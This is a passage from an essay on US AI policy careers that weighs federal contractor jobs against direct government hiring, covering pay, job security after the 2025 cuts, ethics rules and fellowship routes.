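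Someone who has worked through these questions can write a better proposal at a think tank or a better bill in a congressional office. They will know which official to call, that a contracting officer may resist a requirement nobody can test, and that an idea is often too late once the request for proposals has gone out.

An outsider can learn the formal rules without joining a firm, because the memos and the Federal Acquisition Regulation are public. Working at a firm also teaches how people apply those rules, but civil servants learn that too. A contractor on a staff augmentation contract might see only one step of the process. The current rewrite of the purchasing rules will also make some details out of date, though the sequence of drafting, review and approval should change less. No study appears to measure how much AI policy employers value this knowledge.

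### Work that employers can't see

Contractors usually can't show their work to the next employer. The agency typically controls the documents and puts its officials' names on them, and some are classified. A candidate who wrote most of a department's AI risk assessment may be able to say only that they "supported AI governance activities".

Security review slows down even harmless publications. RAND finished its guide to the clearance process in December 2025 but then had to put it through a Pentagon review before release, even though the guide contains no secrets and is meant to help applicants.

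Having no public writing is a serious disadvantage in AI policy, where think tanks and congressional offices often judge people by what they have written. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the 2025 AI Action Plan, had published widely on AI policy before joining the White House. A contractor with equally good ideas but no public writing would have been much harder to find. References from officials can partly make up for this, especially inside government, where the new manager may know the previous one.

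### Five careers

Public biographies show that some people have moved from contractors into influential AI posts. Gregory Barbaccia spent about ten years at Palantir, a large government software contractor, and later became federal chief information officer, a post within OMB, in January 2025. Jacob Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive before becoming the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, a job that includes work on international agreements about AI supply chains.

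Two others came from organisations that run federally funded research and development centers. Radha Plumb was an economist at RAND, then worked at Facebook, Google and the Pentagon before taking charge of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in 2024. William Streilein went from MIT Lincoln Laboratory to become that office's chief technology officer. Mark Beall, the fifth, had led AI policy work at the Pentagon before Gladstone.

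None of the five went straight from a junior advisory job at a services firm to an AI policy post, the route most readers would be considering. Barbaccia and Helberg came from a software company, and Streilein had a long technical career. Plumb left RAND several jobs before the AI post, so it is hard to know how much the years there contributed. Their clearances and knowledge of government processes may have helped, but so may their seniority, technical skill or political connections.

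The sample is also badly biased. It starts with people who reached prominent posts and works backwards, so it leaves out everyone who tried the same route and stayed at a contractor or left the field. It probably misses some successes too, since a mid-level analyst who moved from a contractor to an intelligence agency's AI office would have little reason to publish a biography. The five careers show that the move is possible but not how likely it is. Estimating that would require following a whole group of junior contractors for several years and comparing them with similar people who took other jobs.

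## How does contracting compare with being hired by the government directly?

The contractor who wrote in 2022 said that firms paid somewhat more and agencies offered more job security. Both have shed many staff since January 2025, so the particular office or contract now matters more than whether the employer is a firm or an agency.

| | Contractor | Direct hire |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Drafts and advises, but can't decide policy | Can decide policy, though junior staff rarely do |
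| Pay | Perhaps 10–20% more salary, for longer hours | Better pension and health insurance |
| Security | Depends on the contract and the firm's other work | Weaker than before 2025, especially in the first year |
| Speed of entry | No official average; some jobs depend on a bid succeeding | 101 days on average in fiscal year 2024 |
| Freedom to move | Regular changes of project within the firm | Temporary postings elsewhere are rarer and more competitive |

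### Authority in a first job

Under the rules, only officials may make policy decisions, but new officials make few of them. A junior analyst at an agency drafts memos for someone more senior, much as a contractor does. The analyst may also draft congressional testimony and replies to members of Congress, which contractors are not allowed to do. The biggest difference is that the agency can later promote the analyst to a post with real authority, while the contractor must leave the firm to get one.

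That promotion may take years, which is why *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job. The guide also argues that even fairly junior people in government can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to agency employees and congressional staff. Both points can be true, since only a minority of junior people work close to a decision maker.

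Promotion within government may be getting faster. Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), said in May 2026 that rules allowing only long-serving employees to advance were changing. He wanted agencies to be able to promote someone who had done a fantastic job for six months, according to *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (Basch, 2026). If agencies do this often, the case against starting in a junior government job gets weaker, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

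### Booz Allen's cuts and lost contracts

Booz Allen had 35,800 employees in March 2025. In May it announced about 2,500 job cuts, mostly in its work for civilian agencies, according to Nextgov's *Booz Allen plans 7% workforce cut*. By October it was cutting senior posts too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Booz Allen Job Cuts Expand as Government Contract Work Slows* (2025). The firm had 31,500 employees in March 2026, 12% fewer than a year earlier, and 30,900 in June.

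When a contract ends, a firm like Booz Allen normally moves the staff to another one. This stopped working in early 2025, when five large technology contracts slowed just as a big programme at the Department of Veterans Affairs ended. Rozanski, the firm's chief executive, told investors that it had to find new work for many people at once while agencies were buying unusually slowly. So an employee's job security depends on the firm's other work as well as on the contract they were hired for.

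Civilian work has shrunk most. It made up 35% of Booz Allen's revenue in the fiscal year to March 2025, and Booz Allen's *Performance with Purpose* (2026) puts it at 29% a year later. Since total revenue also fell, civilian revenue must have dropped by more than a fifth.

The decline continued in the October 2026 results. Quarterly revenue was $2.78 billion, 3.9% lower than a year before, according to *Booz Allen Hamilton (NYSE:BAH) Posts Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.28 EPS* (Ryder, 2026). Civilian revenue fell 15%, mainly because contracts shrank when they came up for renewal and new programmes started late. National security revenue grew 6%, excluding billable expenses (mostly subcontractor payments that the firm passes on to its customers). The civilian decline is bad news for people who want AI policy work at a contractor, because much of the paperwork on agencies' own use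 of AI is at civilian agencies.

A customer can also drop a firm for reasons unrelated to a particular analyst. In January 2026 the Treasury cancelled $21 million of Booz Allen contracts. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the firm of failing to protect taxpayers' data, including President Trump's tax returns, as Bloomberg Law's *US Treasury Says It’s Canceled Booz Allen Hamilton Contracts* (2026) reported. Two days later the Pentagon said it still had $8.8 billion in active contracts with the firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Booz’s Pentagon Contracts Still Active After Treasury Squeeze* (2026).

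The Treasury contracts were worth only about 0.2% of Booz Allen's annual revenue, so the firm could absorb the loss. But the job of an analyst on those contracts was secure only if the firm had other work for them. Much of the remaining work was for the Pentagon, so a security clearance could have made it easier to move to another project.

The government has also been scrutinising consulting firms as a group. In February 2025 the General Services Administration, its central purchasing agency, ordered a review of contracts with ten firms, including Booz Allen. By May it had widened the review to 19 firms, encouraged by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. Washington Technology's *Booz Allen's view of itself in a world of more direct tech* (July 2026) reported that the administration had ended or cut back many of Booz Allen's services contracts over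 the previous year. It is unclear how many of those losses came from the review.

### Why a firm may need fewer analysts

The type of contract also affects hiring. Under a cost-plus contract, the agency repays the firm's costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm receives an agreed sum no matter how many people it uses.

Suppose a project needs five analysts who cost the firm $180,000 each, including overheads. With an 8% fee, a cost-plus contract brings in $972,000, of which $72,000 is profit. If better software lets three analysts do the job, revenue falls to $583,200 and profit to $43,200. Under a fixed-price contract for $972,000, revenue would stay the same and profit would rise to $432,000, minus the cost of the software.

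Booz Allen's figures for the quarter to June 2026 fit this pattern. Headcount was 7.5% lower than a year earlier and revenue 4.2% lower, but adjusted profit was 7.4% higher. But the layoffs themselves would have saved money, so these figures can't show how much the type of contract mattered.

An executive order now pushes agencies towards fixed-price contracts. Rozanski said agencies are most open to switching when deciding whether to extend a contract for another year, Washington Technology reported. Fixed prices haven't protected the firm from cuts, since many of the civilian contracts that agencies reduced were fixed-price. Most of the firm's national security work is still cost-plus, so an additional analyst most reliably brings in revenue there.

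### Federal jobs after 2025

Federal agencies also lost many employees in 2025. Nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies that year and about 127,000 joined, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The agencies' combined workforce shrank by more than 11%, close to Booz Allen's 12% over a similar period. Losses ranged from about 1% at the Department of Homeland Security to over 45% at the Department of Education.

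A hiring freeze limited recruitment to "mission-critical" roles. OPM expected more than 90% of the year's departures to come from voluntary programmes and natural attrition. Many employees left under the deferred resignation programme, which gave them months of paid leave if they agreed to go. OPM's *Workforce Changes* (2026) counts 141,084 of these departures. Some employees accepted the offer while agencies were planning layoffs, so OPM's 90% figure probably understates the pressure they were under.

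By OPM's count, the federal government had 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than on 20 January 2025. GAO found that the workforce had already shrunk by nearly 256,000 by January 2026, which suggests that it has roughly stopped shrinking. But the two counts cover different sets of agencies, and OPM's is missing some Pentagon data.

New federal employees have the least protection against dismissal. Most serve a probationary period, usually a year, during which they have few rights to appeal. In February 2025 agencies dismissed thousands of people on probation. Under an executive order issued that April, a probationary employee's job ends automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest.

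In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan to move career staff who influence policy into a separate category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, where agencies can dismiss them more easily. OPM estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 posts. A civil servant who gets a more influential AI job may therefore lose some job security.

### What newcomers can apply for

OPM now wants agencies to hire again, partly with money now spent on contractors. Kupor told Congress that many contractors were "full-time employees in disguise". According to FedManager's *Federal Hiring Push, Contractor Cuts, Faster Retirements*, he has encouraged agencies to treat the money for employees and contractors as one budget, and to look for chances to employ more staff and spend less on contractors. If agencies follow this advice, some staff augmentation jobs will become civil service jobs.

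The main entry point for graduates is U.S. Gov Early Careers, a recruitment programme covering human resources, finance, procurement, information technology, investigations, and strategy and operations. None of these tracks is specific to AI policy, though procurement probably comes closest. Current students can also apply for Pathways internships, which are paid and can lead directly to a permanent job. Joining the Early Careers talent network only creates a profile, so people still have to apply for each job.

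Technology specialists have another option in Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025. It wanted to hire 1,000 people by the end of March, mostly at salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). But agencies didn't receive their first lists of candidates, for two-year jobs in software and data engineering, until March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates for agencies to consider* (2026). Tech Force had hired about 200 people by late May, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

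That was a fifth of the target, but it wasn't bad by past standards. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Tech Force is still a poor match for most policy graduates because its first openings were for engineers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests the abilities of American and foreign AI systems and is developing ways to check for misuse and loss of control, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*. Jobs there deal with frontier models much more directly than a compliance contract at a benefits agency does. They probably also favour people who can design or run technical tests.

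Federal hiring is slow, taking 101 days on average in fiscal year 2024. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* set a target of 80 days. Agencies must usually advertise vacancies publicly and follow OPM's eligibility rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* explains. Private firms have more freedom and can probably hire faster, unless the job depends on winning a contract.

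### Pay, including the extra hours

The 2022 contractor estimated that contractors earn perhaps 10–20% more than federal employees of the same seniority, but thought that better federal benefits, such as cheaper health insurance and a pension, could cancel this out. Contractors also work longer hours. An extra hour each night adds 12.5% to a 40-hour week, so a salary 10–20% higher works out at between 2% less and 7% more per hour.

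Kupor's estimate was much higher, at 25–100% more than a federal employee would get. But Kupor was arguing for cutting contractors, and may have meant what agencies pay the firms, which also covers overheads and profit. Those payments could be far above federal pay even if the analysts' salaries were not.

The Congressional Budget Office has compared federal and private-sector compensation, including benefits, several times. It has found that federal employees with doctorates or professional degrees receive less than similar private-sector workers, while those with the least education receive more. But the comparison covers the private sector as a whole, so it doesn't show how an agency analyst's compensation differs from that of a contractor working in the same office.

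Student loans could matter more than salary. The government forgives a public servant's remaining federal student loans after ten years of qualifying payments, but employees of for-profit contractors generally don't qualify. The 2022 writer slightly preferred a firm for people who planned to stay only a few years, and government for those who wanted a whole career in government.

### Ethics rules on changing sides

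A contractor who joins an agency can't immediately work on everything there. Under the executive branch's standards of conduct, new officials should generally stay out of specific matters involving their former employer for a year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. An agency can authorise exceptions. The period is two years if the firm gave the person an unusual payment of more than $10,000 when they left. A separate criminal law bars officials from matters that would affect their finances, so a new official may have to sell shares in the old firm.

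These rules restrict purchasing decisions more than policymaking. A former Booz Allen analyst would need permission to help choose between Booz Allen and its rivals for a contract that year, but could normally help write a government-wide memo on AI purchasing, because the memo isn't about any particular company.

Moving from government to a contractor can bring longer restrictions. Former officials can never represent a firm to the government on a contract they worked on personally and substantially while in office. Officials who had certain important roles in contracts worth more than $10 million can't accept pay from the winning firm for a year. Few junior staff have such roles, so the rules shouldn't stop most of them from trying both kinds of work.

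### Career advisers and the fellowship route

Career advisers say little about contractors. 80,000 Hours covers them in one short passage, with RAND and federally funded research centers as its examples. It says that people commonly move between these organizations and government throughout their careers, whether to gain experience early on or to wait while their party is out of power. This supports taking an offer from RAND much more than it supports taking a job maintaining an agency's AI inventory.

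80,000 Hours' more general advice is to choose early jobs for the people, knowledge, skills and credentials they offer, even if the jobs don't involve AI. By that standard, a contractor job might be good for building skills and contacts within one agency, but bad for producing written work to show the next employer. 80,000 Hours adds that people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years should probably move into AI work sooner, so a long spell on an unrelated contract would be harder for them to justify.

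For practical details, 80,000 Hours recommends Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. 80,000 Hours says the site profiles Congress, think tanks and federal agencies, but doesn't say whether it covers contractors.

The 2022 contractor reached a similar conclusion from experience, rating the work mediocre for direct impact but high in career value. The contractor thought it did more good than equivalent work for private companies, though it offered less training, and presented this as a personal view of federal contracting in general.

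Fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress are a third route. They place people in policy jobs and can help them avoid the usual hiring hurdles, so the 80,000 Hours guide ranks fellowships among the best ways in. Many require an advanced degree. Applicants should check that a programme still exists. In February 2025, President Trump ordered OPM to end the Presidential Management Fellowship, which the guide mentions.

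### One graduate, two offers

A hypothetical graduate with a master's degree in public policy, some student debt and no security clearance has two job offers. A large contractor offers $80,000 to prepare AI compliance documents for the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the Commerce Department offers $70,000 for a junior procurement job.

Without more information, the Commerce job looks slightly better. The hourly pay is about the same if the contractor expects an extra hour each night. Commerce also includes CAISI and the bureau that controls exports of AI chips, so the graduate could later apply for a more relevant post without leaving the department.

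The choice could change once the graduate learns what each job involves. The procurement office might mostly buy furniture and vehicles, while the contractor's analyst might brief the chief AI officer every week. In that case, the contractor would offer more relevant experience and better contacts, even though its analyst couldn't approve anything.

The graduate should also ask when the agency next decides whether to extend the contract, and what happened to the firm's staff when its last big contract ended. If the decision is three months away and the firm laid people off last time, the extra $10,000 is poor compensation for the risk. A contract with two funded years left would be much safer, perhaps safer than a probationary year at an agency that is still cutting staff.

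The choice also depends on the graduate's long-term plans. Ten years in government could clear a large student debt, which would easily outweigh the difference in salary. But if the graduate wants to work on military AI, and the contractor will sponsor a clearance and move them to a Pentagon project within a year, the contractor's offer is probably better.
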